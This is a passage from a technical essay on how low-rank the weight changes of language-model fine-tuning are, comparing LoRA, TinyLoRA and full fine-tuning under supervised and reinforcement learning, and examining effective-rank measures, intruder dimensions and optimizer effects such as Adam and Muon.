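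Biderman and colleagues used about 20 billion tokens for continued pretraining, or further training on raw text or code. By the same arithmetic, storing all of those tokens would take 10 billion parameters, more than the 7 billion in their model. This overestimates the number needed, because a model can learn general patterns without memorizing every token, and nobody knows how many fewer parameters that takes. But the calculation helps explain the contrast between the two studies, in which LoRA did well on typical fine-tuning datasets but fell behind full fine-tuning at standard ranks when the amount of data approached that of pretraining.

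Memorization is a cleaner test because the experimenter controls how much the adapter must store. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) reports that higher-rank adapters memorized more under the same training setup. At a fixed rank, performance eventually dropped as the number of facts grew, and at higher ranks it took more facts to cause the drop. As with the random labels in Li and colleagues' experiment, the facts share no common rule, so each additional one uses some of the adapter's capacity.

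An adapter's performance depends on which matrices it modifies as well as on its parameter count. On Llama-3.1-8B, adapters of rank 256 on the attention matrices did worse than adapters of rank 128 on the MLP matrices, although both had about 250 million parameters. Adding attention adapters to the MLP adapters did not improve results further. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, so their results may understate what LoRA can do at a given rank on harder tasks.

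LoRA's performance also dropped more than full fine-tuning's when Thinking Machines used large batches of examples at each step, and raising the rank did not help. This is probably because training a product of two matrices works differently from training one matrix directly. A gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning therefore does not always mean that the rank is too low.

The main result has some independent support. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, a public code repository, reports that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B in both supervised and reinforcement learning. The supervised test used only 6,400 examples, so it confirms the finding for small datasets and leaves the capacity limit untested.

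### Reinforcement learning with 13 numbers

In reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model writes several solutions to a problem, called episodes, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the successful solutions more likely and the unsuccessful ones less likely. An episode's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for the same problem, determines how strongly it affects training.

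Thinking Machines' finding that rank one matches full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning comes mainly from tests of Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems). It avoided Qwen models for these tests because their pretraining had included data meant to improve mathematics, which makes it harder to see what reinforcement learning adds. A larger experiment did use Qwen3-8B, on the DeepMath dataset. Adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning improved almost identically, and in all cases the solutions became longer, with more checking and backtracking.

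*Structure Over Scale* (2026) also found rank one sufficient for Qwen3-8B, on a hard subset of DeepMath, but accuracy fell at high ranks. It was 79.3% at ranks 1 and 4, 73.1% at rank 64, and only 4.7% at rank 128. A rank-128 adapter can represent every rank-one change, so the collapse cannot be due to a lack of capacity. It more likely reflects unstable training, and the experiment used only one random seed. Thinking Machines, which chose the best learning rate for each setting, saw no collapse.

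Rank one is the lowest rank LoRA allows, but it still leaves about 3 million numbers to train on an 8-billion-parameter model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further with a method called TinyLoRA. They apply the SVD to each pretrained matrix and keep its two leading directions, with output patterns $U$, strengths $\Sigma$ and input patterns $V$. The change to the matrix is

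$$\Delta W = U \Sigma \Big( \sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i \Big) V^\top .$$

In TinyLoRA, the $P_i$ are fixed random 2 × 2 matrices, and training adjusts only the $u$ numbers $v_1, \dots, v_u$. Many weight matrices can share these numbers, so the whole model can have as few as one trainable value. The change to each weight matrix has rank at most two.

Training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% accuracy on GSM8K. The paper is inconsistent about the model's starting accuracy. The text gives 76%, but the results table gives 88.2% for this model and 76.0% for the 3-billion-parameter version. The gain is therefore either about 15 points or about 3.

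The harder benchmarks are better evidence. Morris and colleagues trained the model on difficult MATH problems and averaged its accuracy over six tests:

| Trained numbers | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 13 | 50.1% | not given |
| 196 | 53.2% | 43.7% |
| 392 | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| 100,352 | 54.6% | 55.0% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% | 59.5% |

For the Instruct model, training 13 parameters achieved about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 achieved 87%. For the Math model, training 196 achieved less than a third. The scores for the untrained and fully fine-tuned models come from another group's paper, so small differences in evaluation could affect these fractions, but training a few hundred parameters clearly produced a large part of the improvement.

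### Few bits or existing skills

Thinking Machines had predicted that reinforcement learning would need little capacity. The update from one episode is the gradient of the solution's log-probability multiplied by the advantage. Only the advantage contains information about which answers earn a reward. If $R$ is the unknown reward function, $G$ the update and $\text{Adv}$ the advantage, then

$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(\text{Adv}) .$$

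The model cannot learn more about the reward from an episode than the advantage contains, which is about one bit if answers are graded right or wrong. The MATH experiment had about 10,000 problems with 32 solutions each, or at most 320,000 bits. A rank-one adapter with 3 million parameters has more than enough capacity to store that. In supervised learning, by contrast, every token of a worked solution provides information, whether or not it matters for the answer.

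A comparison by Morris and colleagues fits this argument. On GSM8K, supervised training brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 83% with 13 trained parameters and 84% with 120, while reinforcement learning brought it to 91% and 95%. But the two methods differed in more than the number of bits. The supervised model had to imitate solutions from the dataset, while the model trained by reinforcement learning worked with its own. Imitating an unfamiliar style may take a larger change even if it teaches no more mathematics. Supervised training on the model's own correct solutions would help separate the effect of style from that of the number of bits.

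The argument from bits also doesn't explain why thirteen parameters can be enough to learn most of the task. It shows only why millions are more than enough. The GSM8K run sampled four solutions to each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes, which gives 90,000 episodes and at most 90,000 bits. Thirteen 16-bit numbers can store 208 bits, less than 1% of that maximum.

Morris and colleagues also suggest that the model already has the necessary knowledge and training only has to change its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. Then 208 bits could be enough, because the change would only have to select a way of using existing skills, not build new ones. Memorized answers cannot explain the improvement, because 208 bits are too few to store the answers to 7,500 problems. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives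 formal guarantees about performance on new problems from how far TinyLoRA compresses the change.

The two explanations predict different results for other models. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained numbers as Llama models to reach the same performance, and that Llama barely improved with fewer than five. If only the bits mattered, models trained on the same problems with the same reward should need changes of similar size. The researchers note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

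*How Low Can You Go* (2026) extends the comparison to more model families. On Qwen2.5-7B, TinyLoRA kept much of LoRA's gain in average accuracy across sampled answers. With $u$ at 4 or below, it changed the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B by at most 1.9 points on GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems. Qwen had less to gain when it always chose the most likely next token, because its accuracy was already higher than with sampling. This suggests that part of the training made good answers more consistent instead of making new ones possible. TinyLoRA also had little effect on DeepSeek-Math-7B, which specializes in mathematics, so relevant pretraining is evidently not enough to make a model steerable with a handful of numbers.

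Li and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a network from random weights, without pretraining. It needed 6,000 coordinates to play Pong, about as many as other networks needed to classify small photographs with supervised learning. Learning from rewards did not by itself make the necessary change tiny, though this is only indirect evidence because the algorithm and the number of episodes were different. *Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that when LoRA adapted small control networks to new tasks, some tasks needed a rank of about 2 to 8. Rank-one adapters, with about 4,000 trainable numbers, often failed to learn a simulated basketball task.

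I would not discard the argument from bits, though, since it explains why reinforcement learning needs no more capacity than it does.

Thinking Machines points out that the bound also depends on the model's existing skills, because a model that never earns a reward gets an advantage of zero every time and learns nothing. Current evidence suggests that the low information content of rewards limits how much a model can learn, and that pretraining largely determines how much it can achieve with so little information.

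### Kinds of training for which a small rank is enough

The evidence that a small rank is enough is strongest for reinforcement learning on mathematics, where rank one matched full fine-tuning in both the Llama and Qwen families. Results from training only tens or hundreds of parameters are much less general because they depend heavily on the model. Morris and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to fields such as science or creative writing.

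In supervised learning, the rank an adapter needs depends on the dataset. The adapter needs enough capacity to store the information in the data that the model hasn't already learned, which can be very little for a classification task and a great deal for billions of tokens of new text.

| Kind of training | Is a small rank enough? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, narrow tasks with short answers | Yes, rank one in some cases | Hu and colleagues, GPT-3 on two tasks |
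| Supervised, instructions and reasoning | Yes for small and medium datasets, but the rank needed grows with the data | Thinking Machines, Llama 3 and Qwen3 |
| Memorizing unrelated facts | Only for a limited number of facts | *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* |
| Continued pretraining on billions of tokens | No, not at standard ranks | Biderman and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | Yes, rank one | Thinking Machines; *Structure Over Scale* |
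| The same with a few hundred trained numbers or fewer | For some Qwen models; much weaker elsewhere | Morris and colleagues; *How Low Can You Go* |
| Reinforcement learning for control tasks | Often, but some tasks need rank 2 to 8 | *Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries* |

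## The measured rank of full fine-tuning

The success of rank-one adapters does not show what training does when every weight can change. Researchers have measured effective ranks for full fine-tuning that range from under 40 for one edited fact to well over 1,000 for billions of tokens of code. The ranks differ partly because of what the models learned and partly because of the measure used, the shape of the matrices and the optimizer.

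### Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics

Biderman and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-2-7B on four datasets. They used two for continued pretraining, on up to 20 billion tokens of either Python code or mathematical web pages. The other two contained questions with worked answers, with 73 million tokens about programming and 103 million about mathematics. On each dataset, they compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. They tested programming on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and mathematics on GSM8K. The table shows the best scores during training, in percent.

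| Training | Test | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining, code | HumanEval | 26.3 | 22.4 |
| Continued pretraining, mathematics | GSM8K | 29.3 | 20.3 |
| Questions and answers, code | HumanEval | 49.7 | 49.8 |
| Questions and answers, mathematics | GSM8K | 64.2 | 63.4 |

The gap in the first row may not be due to rank alone. Biderman and colleagues report sweeping the learning rate for each method, but the final runs on code used the same rate for LoRA as for full fine-tuning. For training on questions and answers, they recommend a LoRA rate about ten times higher.

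*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* looks for an explanation of LoRA's weaker results in the singular values of the pretrained weights $W_0$, the fine-tuned weights $W$ and their difference $\Delta W$. It covers only continued pretraining on code, where LoRA had clearly fallen behind full fine-tuning, at eight checkpoints between 0.25 and 20 billion tokens. In the query matrix of layer 26, training hardly changed the spectrum of the weights. The singular values of $\Delta W$ were much smaller than those of $W$ but fell off at a similar, slow rate, and it took more than 1,500 of the 4,096 directions to reach 90% of the total.

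At the first checkpoint, the 90% effective ranks were already 10 to 100 times typical LoRA ranks, and they rose with more data. MLP matrices had higher ranks than attention matrices, and the first and last layers tended to have lower ranks than the middle ones.

These ranks do not closely track the benefit of full fine-tuning. After 0.25 billion tokens, the fully fine-tuned model solved 15.2% of the HumanEval problems and the model with a rank-16 adapter solved 14.3%, a difference of one or two problems. So $\Delta W$ had a high effective rank before full fine-tuning had a measurable advantage over a rank-16 change. By 20 billion tokens the advantage had grown to ten percentage points, and the additional directions may have contributed to it.

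### The rank of pure noise

Biderman and colleagues saw "nothing extraordinary" in these spectra because of a comparison with random noise. They took two 1000 × 1000 matrices of independent random numbers and added the second to the first at a tenth of its strength. Both matrices and their sum had high rank. Since the matrix that stood in for the pretrained weights was random too, this shows that noise can produce such a spectrum, but not that it produced the spectrum of Llama's weight change.

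Random matrix theory predicts that a 4096 × 4096 matrix of independent random numbers has a 90% effective rank of about 2,100, or 51% of its width. Llama's pretrained query matrix has a similar effective rank, about 2,000, although it plainly contains a lot of structure. An effective rank near half the width is therefore consistent with both pure noise and a matrix in which thousands of patterns matter.

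The noise baseline depends on the shape of the matrix, which complicates the comparison between layer types. Llama-2-7B's attention matrices are square, while its MLP matrices measure 4,096 by 11,008. Both have a maximum rank of 4,096, but the singular values of a random matrix are more even when it is rectangular. Pure noise in the MLP shape has a 90% effective rank of about 2,900. If training had added only noise, the effective rank would therefore have been about 40% higher for the MLP matrices than for the attention matrices. The difference that Biderman and colleagues found may still reflect learning, since MLP adapters also improved LoRA's performance more than attention adapters did, but one would have to subtract the effect of shape first.

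It is hard to say that full fine-tuning "learned" a high-rank change, because "learned" can mean different things. The learned part of $\Delta W$ could be all of it, since training produced it. It could be only what the data consistently pushed toward, excluding the effects of random batch order. Or, more strictly still, it could be only what is necessary for the model's new ability. The singular values measure all of $\Delta W$ and cannot separate out the two narrower parts.

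The growth of the rank with more data is also inconclusive. Updates that repeat in the same direction add up in proportion to the number of steps, while random updates partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of that number. After 100 steps of equal size, the repeated updates sum to 100 times the size of one step, and the random ones typically to about 10 times. If training on code had kept pushing the weights in the same few directions, their share of $\Delta W$ would have grown and the effective rank would have fallen. It rose instead, so either new data kept adding new directions, or the early consistent updates faded as the model corrected its errors while noise kept accumulating.

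Fine-tuning twice on the same code, with the batches in a different order each time, would help to distinguish these explanations. Anything the two weight changes shared could not come from the batch order. The parts that differed might still be useful, because two networks can solve the same problem in different ways.

### Equal scores and intruder directions

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* compares the two methods on RoBERTa-base, trained for six classification tasks, and on Llama models trained for code, mathematics or instruction following. Several of the Llama checkpoints came from Biderman and colleagues. The two methods sometimes scored nearly the same. On QQP, for example, RoBERTa-base reached 91.5% accuracy with full fine-tuning and 90.9% with LoRA at rank 8.

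The comparison concerns the singular directions of the trained matrix $W$. After full fine-tuning, each of the leading directions still closely resembled one from the pretrained matrix and had a similar strength. After LoRA, some of the strongest directions resembled none of the old ones. The paper calls them intruder dimensions. With $x_i$ for the singular vectors of $W_0$, a singular vector $y$ of $W$ is an intruder if

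$$\max_i \cos(y, x_i) < \epsilon ,$$

where the threshold $\epsilon$ is a choice, such as 0.5. It may seem odd that a vector can be unlike every $x_i$ when the $x_i$ together span the whole space. In 768 dimensions, however, a vector that leans equally toward all of them has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.04$ with each.

An example shows why low rank favors intruders. Suppose the singular values of $W_0$ are all below 5 and the squared entries of $\Delta W$ add up to 100. If $\Delta W$ has rank one, its single direction has a singular value of 10 and becomes the leading direction of $W$, as an intruder. If the same total is spread equally over 1,000 directions, each has a singular value of about 0.3, which is too small to displace the strongest pretrained directions.

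The measurements fit this account. Among the ten leading directions of each matrix, full fine-tuning almost never produced an intruder. In Llama-2-7B, LoRA produced them at ranks up to 256, whereas a rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics produced none and looked much like full fine-tuning. Rank is only one cause. Higher learning rates produced more intruders at similar final accuracy, while freezing $A$ at random patterns of equal strength and training only $B$ sharply reduced their number. For code, LoRA and full fine-tuning had similar numbers of intruders when counted across the whole spectrum of each matrix rather than only the leading directions.

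Intruders matter because they are correlated with forgetting, the loss of abilities that the model had before fine-tuning. When RoBERTa-base was fine-tuned with different learning rates, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with error on pretraining text. For Llama-2-7B the correlation was 0.59. The number of intruders did not correlate significantly with accuracy on the new task in either model.

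To test for a causal link, the study weakened the strongest intruder in each matrix after training. If that intruder has strength $\sigma$ and patterns $u$ and $v$, the new weights are

$$W_0 + \Delta W + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma\, u v^\top ,$$

so $\lambda = 1$ changes nothing and $\lambda = 0$ deletes the intruder. In Llama-2-7B trained on mathematics at rank 256, $\lambda = 0.3$ removed a third of the forgetting and lowered the score by only 0.1%. Weakening a neighboring pretrained direction had the opposite effect and made forgetting worse.

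This is good evidence that some intruders are stronger than the new task requires, but weaker evidence that their unfamiliar direction causes the damage. At low rank, an intruder makes up much of $\Delta W$, so weakening it moves the model back toward its pretrained weights, and almost any such step should restore old abilities. A better control would shrink all of $\Delta W$ by the same total amount. Weakening the intruders also hurt performance in some cases. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the Llama model with a rank-16 adapter lost 15% of its score on mathematics, and RoBERTa-base with a rank-one adapter lost 8% of its accuracy on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

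Despite its intruder dimensions, LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning when the model learned a single task. In Biderman and colleagues' code experiment, rank-256 LoRA averaged 61.7% on three tests of general reasoning after 20 billion tokens, while full fine-tuning averaged 54.5%. So a high-rank change can leave the leading pretrained directions nearly intact and still harm the model's other abilities more than LoRA does. The leading part of the spectrum therefore only partly predicts both forgetting and learning.

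### One edited fact

The number of things the models above learned is unknown, so there is nothing to compare their measured rank to. Iofinova and Alistarh avoided this problem with Behemoth, a generator of artificial facts. They trained a 31-million-parameter transformer on 120,000 invented subjects, each with six attributes that could take 400 values. The model recalled about 95% of the facts.

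Replacing one of 400 possible values with another takes less than 9 bits, so even the effective rank of under 40 for a single edit is far higher than one would expect from so little information. The training data account for some of the difference. To preserve the model's other knowledge, each edit mixed 250 repetitions of the new fact with 125 other facts that had the same value and 500 drawn at random, and all of these examples contribute gradients.

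Longer training may partly explain why the effective ranks were much higher for ten edits. The training set for ten edits was ten single-edit sets shuffled together, and full fine-tuning passed through it once, so the model took about ten times as many steps as it did for a single edit. Noise accumulated over the extra steps would raise the effective rank, as would the additional facts.

For a single edit, LoRA succeeded at rank 32, which is consistent with the effective rank predicting the necessary adapter rank. However, 32 was the lowest rank that Iofinova and Alistarh tried, so the necessary rank could be anywhere from 1 to 32. A more direct reason to distrust the prediction is that the measured rank dropped when only some layers could change. The rank a task requires can't depend on which of several successful solutions we measure.

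They also tried to make the model forget one attribute by training it to give that attribute the same value for every subject. The model could have done this by keeping its stored facts and learning one new output for that attribute, but training again did not make so simple a change. The edit worked best with rank-128 adapters or full fine-tuning, and the model's accuracy on other facts fell to between 70% and 80%.

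A higher rank did not make forgetting more thorough, either. In one version of the data, the first attribute's value always determined the second's. When Iofinova and Alistarh trained the model to forget the first attribute, low-rank adapters often erased the second as well, but full fine-tuning left it almost unchanged. Full fine-tuning had changed the model's answer about the first attribute without removing the information behind it.

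### Reinforcement learning: nearly full rank and one dominant direction

Studies of reinforcement learning report results that seem incompatible. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that training changed only 5% to 30% of the weights, yet the change to nearly every weight matrix had almost full rank. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept only the leading singular direction of the weight change and recovered more than 99% of the improvement in reasoning.

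The two results are compatible because the first concerns algebraic rank and the second functional rank.

Sparsity can even create the high rank. Take a 1000 × 1000 change in which every entry is 0.01, which has rank one and a singular value of 10. Now set a random 80% of the entries to zero. What remains practically always has rank 1000, because the gaps fall in different places in every row. But its leading singular value is about 2, and all the others are below about 0.25. The different measures give very different numbers for this one matrix:

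| Measure | Before deleting entries | After deleting 80% of them |
|---|---|---|
| Algebraic rank | 1 | 1000 |
| 90% effective rank | 1 | About 470 |
| Stable rank | 1 | About 5 |
| Strength of the first direction relative to the second | No second direction | About 8 to 1 |

Something similar can happen when a computer stores weights in bfloat16, a widely used 16-bit format that rounds away changes smaller than about 0.2% of the weight. A weak, regular pattern of changes can then survive in some weights and vanish in others. This may or may not explain the sparsity in real models, but it shows that a $\Delta W$ with many zeros need not have low rank.

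The recovery result also shows more than the success of rank-one adapters does, because Cai and colleagues truncated the change that training had made. Judged by reasoning scores after reinforcement learning, unrestricted training apparently found a good rank-one change.

### Division by Adam

Optimizers turn gradients into weight changes, and they do not have to preserve the rank. Adam keeps a running average $M$ of the gradient and another, $V$, of its squared entries. Leaving out small corrections, the step for the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ is

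$$-\eta\,\frac{M_{ij}}{\sqrt{V_{ij}}} .$$

At the first step, $M$ is the gradient and $\sqrt{V}$ is its absolute value, so $M/\sqrt{V}$ is the sign of the gradient. Every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount.

If the gradient has rank one, taking the signs of its entries gives a step that also has rank one, because the signs of a column times a row are the signs of the column times the signs of the row. More generally, dividing the gradient entry by entry by $\sqrt{V}$ preserves its rank whenever $\sqrt{V}$ is itself a column times a row, because the division then only rescales whole rows and columns.

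With a rank-two gradient, the guarantee is gone:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5&-1.5\\1.5&0.5&-0.5\\2.5&1.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&-1\\1&1&-1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The middle row of the left matrix is the average of the other two, so the matrix has rank two. The matrix of signs has rank three. When the same pattern is extended to 256 units, taking signs turns a gradient of rank two into a step of rank 256.

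Yet most of the new directions in that step are weak. The step's 90% effective rank is only 4, and its stable rank is about 2.5. This helps explain how the small recurrent networks of Schuessler and colleagues could have low functional ranks after training with Adam, and why plain gradient descent gave similar results. Pellegrino and colleagues' bounds limit the singular values of the gradient, so they do not automatically apply to Adam's steps, and low rank under Adam has to be measured case by case.

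Adam can raise the rank much more when a strong pattern affects only some of the weights and the rest receive noise. Suppose a 1000 × 1000 gradient has a 100 × 100 block of 1s, and every other entry is randomly 0.01 or −0.01. Its stable rank is about 1. In Adam's first update, the noise entries are as large as those in the block, and the stable rank is more than 80. In later steps, averaging weakens the random entries, but they still make up a much larger share of the update than they would in plain gradient descent.

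Part of the long tail in the Llama-2-7B spectra, which raises the measured rank, may be due to the optimizer. Biderman and colleagues trained with LionW, which moves each weight up or down by a fixed amount according to the sign of an averaged gradient. They found that it gave better accuracy than AdamW, a common version of Adam. The full fine-tuning runs on RoBERTa-base used Adam, and their entropy-based effective rank exceeded 400 out of 768, so a high rank is not peculiar to LionW. But Adam also amplifies weak gradient entries, and neither result shows what plain gradient descent would have done on the same data.

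### Equal singular values under Muon

Muon, a newer optimizer, changes the singular values directly. If the averaged gradient has the SVD $M = U\Sigma V^\top$ (with $V$ now standing for the input patterns), Muon's step is approximately

$$-\eta\, U V^\top .$$

Muon makes all the strengths (singular values) in the averaged gradient equal without changing the directions. With exact arithmetic, a gradient of rank two would still give a step of rank two, but if its singular values were 10 and 0.01, both would become 1. Real averaged gradients contain noise in nearly all directions, and Muon gives these directions the same strength as the strongest pattern.

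Adam and Muon can both make updates less low-rank. Adam can add directions that the gradient did not contain. Muon adds none, apart from numerical error, but it makes the leading directions and the tail about equal in size within each step. The total change over many steps can still have a clear leading part, because patterns that persist add up faster than noise that varies from one step to the next.

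Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, worked out the difference for a linear problem with a single example, in which the weights have to turn an input $x$ into an output $y$. Starting from zero and using only the signs of the gradient as a stand-in for Adam, training converges to

$$W = \frac{y\,\text{sign}(x)^\top}{\|x\|_1}, \qquad\text{whereas Muon gives}\qquad W = \frac{y\,x^\top}{\|x\|_2^2} .$$

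Here $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute entries of $x$, and $\|x\|_2^2$ is the sum of their squares. For $x = (3, 4)$ and $y = 1$, the first solution is $(1/7, 1/7)$ and the second is $(0.12, 0.16)$. Both fit the example exactly. Of all the solutions that do, the first has the smallest maximum entry and the second has the smallest maximum singular value. Both have rank one, so with one example the optimizers' solutions differ in direction but not in rank.

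The weights of language models trained with different optimizers seem to differ in rank. Qu and colleagues pretrained NanoChat, a 561-million-parameter model, on about 11 billion tokens, once with Muon and once with Adam. The query, key and value matrices had a notably higher stable rank in the Muon version. This result describes the trained weights $W$, not a fine-tuning change, but it is direct evidence that the choice of optimizer can change the spectrum even when the model and data are the same.

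### Switching optimizers for fine-tuning

Most open models were pretrained with Adam, so it matters whether one can fine-tune them with Muon. Qu and colleagues tested all combinations by fine-tuning both NanoChat versions on Wikipedia text, using rank 8 for LoRA. The table shows perplexity, a measure of prediction error, divided by its value before fine-tuning, so lower is better.

| Fine-tuning method | Pretrained with Muon | Pretrained with Adam |
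|---|---|---|
| Full, Muon | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| Full, Adam | 0.739 | 0.710 |
| LoRA, Muon | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| LoRA, Adam | 0.733 | 0.721 |

With full fine-tuning, keeping the pretraining optimizer gave better results than switching. LoRA reduced the penalty for switching by 39% for the model pretrained with Muon and by 78% for the one pretrained with Adam. The 78% figure overstates the benefit, because LoRA made the Adam-pretrained model worse with either optimizer. The gap narrowed because the result with Adam worsened more than the result with Muon. For the Muon-pretrained model, LoRA improved the result of switching to Adam.

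Qu and colleagues attribute Muon's worse results to disruption of what the model already knows. Their results on Llama-2-7B, which Meta pretrained with Adam, support this. After full fine-tuning on mathematics, the model scored 57.4% on GSM8K with Muon and 61.7% with Adam. Its average score on commonsense tests fell from 63.5% to 55.4% with Muon and to 56.8% with Adam. The model learned less and forgot more with Muon, which rules out the explanation that Muon simply trained it harder. With LoRA at rank 8, both optimizers scored about 59.6% on mathematics.

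They also used cosine distance to measure how far the weights had turned from their pretrained values. On mathematics and code, Muon's distance under full fine-tuning was 5.6 to 7.4 times Adam's. On instruction data, where switching optimizers did not lower commonsense test scores, Muon's distance was smaller than Adam's. A change of any rank can be large or small, so these distances do not measure rank. Spreading the change over more directions is one plausible reason for the damage, but the distances cannot distinguish that effect from the effect of a larger change.

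Varying the adapter rank from 2 to 512 gives a more direct test. In Llama-2-7B trained on mathematics, Muon matched or beat Adam at low and moderate ranks, but at high ranks Adam kept improving while Muon got worse. On code, the two stayed close at every rank. In an image model trained to recognize types of car, Muon's advantage grew with the rank. The best rank for an adapter therefore depends on the optimizer as well as the task.

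## How starting weights and network size affect the rank

A weight change is the difference between the trained weights and the starting weights, so its rank depends on where training started. The small recurrent networks started from random weights. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that language models typically do too. Fine-tuning starts from a model that already has most of the ability, so pretraining is the closer counterpart to training the small networks.

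The starting weights, whether random or pretrained, influence which directions training adds, and those directions depend on the starting weights to work.

### Random weights that amplify the change

Schuessler and colleagues tested this dependence by shuffling the entries of $W_0$ after training while keeping $\Delta W$ unchanged. Shuffling preserves the strength of the random weights and destroys only their arrangement. The loss rose sharply on all three laboratory tasks, except when the starting weights were very weak. So $\Delta W$ depends on the specific random matrix that was present during training.

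The linear network with one input and one output shows how this fit arises. If the starting weights are zero, the input pattern $m$ passes through unchanged and the first update is proportional to $w m^\top$. Random starting weights add echoes, and the settled activity before training becomes

$$Bm = m + W_0 m + W_0^2 m + \dots, \qquad B = (I - W_0)^{-1}.$$

Each pass through $W_0$ multiplies the squared length of a pattern by about $g^2$, where $g$ is the strength of the starting weights. In a large network the echoes are nearly perpendicular to one another, so their squared lengths add up. For $g$ below 1, the squared length of $Bm$ is

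$$\beta = 1 + g^2 + g^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-g^2}.$$

The error signal travels back through the same connections and becomes $B^\top w$, which has the same squared length. The first update is proportional to $(B^\top w)(Bm)^\top$. It still has rank one, but both of its patterns now depend on $W_0$.

This speeds up learning in two ways. The gradient is $\beta$ times as large, and a change of a given size has $\beta$ times as much effect on the output. To a first approximation, learning is therefore faster by a factor of

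$$\beta^2 = \frac{1}{(1-g^2)^2}.$$

For $g = 0.6$, $\beta$ is $1/0.64 \approx 1.56$. The network learns about 2.4 times as fast as one without starting weights, and the final weight change is 0.64 times as large. Shuffling $W_0$ removes the amplification, so the output falls to $1/\beta^2$, or 41%, of the target. The error is then 59% of the target, and the loss is $0.59^2 \approx 35\%$ of what it was before training. For $g = 0.9$, the same formulas give a speedup of 28 and a loss after shuffling of 93% of its value before training, so shuffling would undo nearly all of the improvement from training.

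In simulations of the linear network, the learning times matched this approximation well. The losses after shuffling matched it only roughly, especially for a large target. In the nonlinear networks, stronger starting weights also sped up learning, until they were so strong that the activity became chaotic and learning slowed again.

Starting weights have a smaller effect on the rank. For a target of 0.5, the third-order formulas give singular values of about 0.41 and 0.01 without starting weights, and about 0.25 and 0.008 with starting weights at $g = 0.6$. The whole change shrinks, but the first singular value is still much larger than the second. On the laboratory tasks, the functional rank rose with $g$ for the flip-flop task and depended less on $g$ for the other two.

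### Weak directions in GPT-3

The shuffling test would not be informative for a language model, because it would erase everything the model knew. Hu and colleagues compared directions instead. They took a query matrix from the middle of GPT-3 and measured how strongly the pretrained weights already connected the adapter's input patterns to its output patterns. With the output patterns as the columns of $U$ and the input patterns as the columns of $V$, this strength is $\lVert U^\top W_0 V\rVert_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *Task-Specific Directions* (2024) restates their "feature amplification factor" as

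$$\frac{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F}{\lVert U^\top W_0 V\rVert_F}.$$

| Quantity | Rank 4 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of $W_0$ along the adapter's directions | 0.32 | 1.90 |
| Strength of $W_0$ along its own leading directions | 21.67 | 37.71 |
| Strength of $W_0$ along random directions | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Size of $\Delta W$ | 6.91 | 3.57 |
| Amplification factor | 21.5 | 1.9 |

At rank 4, the pretrained weights were 16 times as strong along the adapter's directions as along random ones, but almost 70 times as strong along their own leading directions as along the adapter's. Hu and colleagues concluded that the adapter amplifies features that the model had learned in pretraining but did not emphasize.

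The evidence for this is the comparison between 0.32 and 0.02, not the factor of 21.5. An adapter of the same size with random directions would have a larger factor, about 350, because $W_0$ is even weaker in those directions. The comparison is still indirect, because $U^\top W_0 V$ covers all 16 pairings of four input patterns with four output patterns, and the adapter strengthens only four of them. If $W_0$ were strong mainly in the other 12, the adapter would be making new connections between familiar patterns.

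*Task-Specific Directions* takes the much lower factor at rank 64 as a sign that only a few directions matter for the task. Part of the drop is arithmetic, because 64 directions give 4,096 pairings, which makes the strength for random directions 16 times higher than at rank 4. Compared with random directions, the pretrained weights were 16 times as strong at rank 4 and about 6 times as strong at rank 64. This smaller drop still fits the idea that most of the extra directions are less related to what the model had learned in pretraining.

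The overlap with $W_0$ probably has different causes in GPT-3 and the recurrent network. In the recurrent network, activity and error signals pass through $W_0$ repeatedly, whereas a transformer applies each query matrix once per token. The overlap in GPT-3 more likely arises because pretraining had already fitted the matrix to the kind of activity that the adapter receives.

### The rank of the starting weights

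Liu, Baratin and colleagues (2023), in *How connectivity structure shapes rich and lazy learning in neural circuits*, truncated random recurrent matrices to various ranks and rescaled them to the same strength. They then trained the networks on three cognitive tasks and on recognizing handwritten digits presented as a sequence. All the networks reached similar losses, but those with low-rank starting weights changed more, both in their weights and in the patterns of activity that represented the inputs. The trend held across network sizes and learning rates. It also held for starting weights modeled on biological circuits, including one matrix based on electron microscopy of neural tissue.

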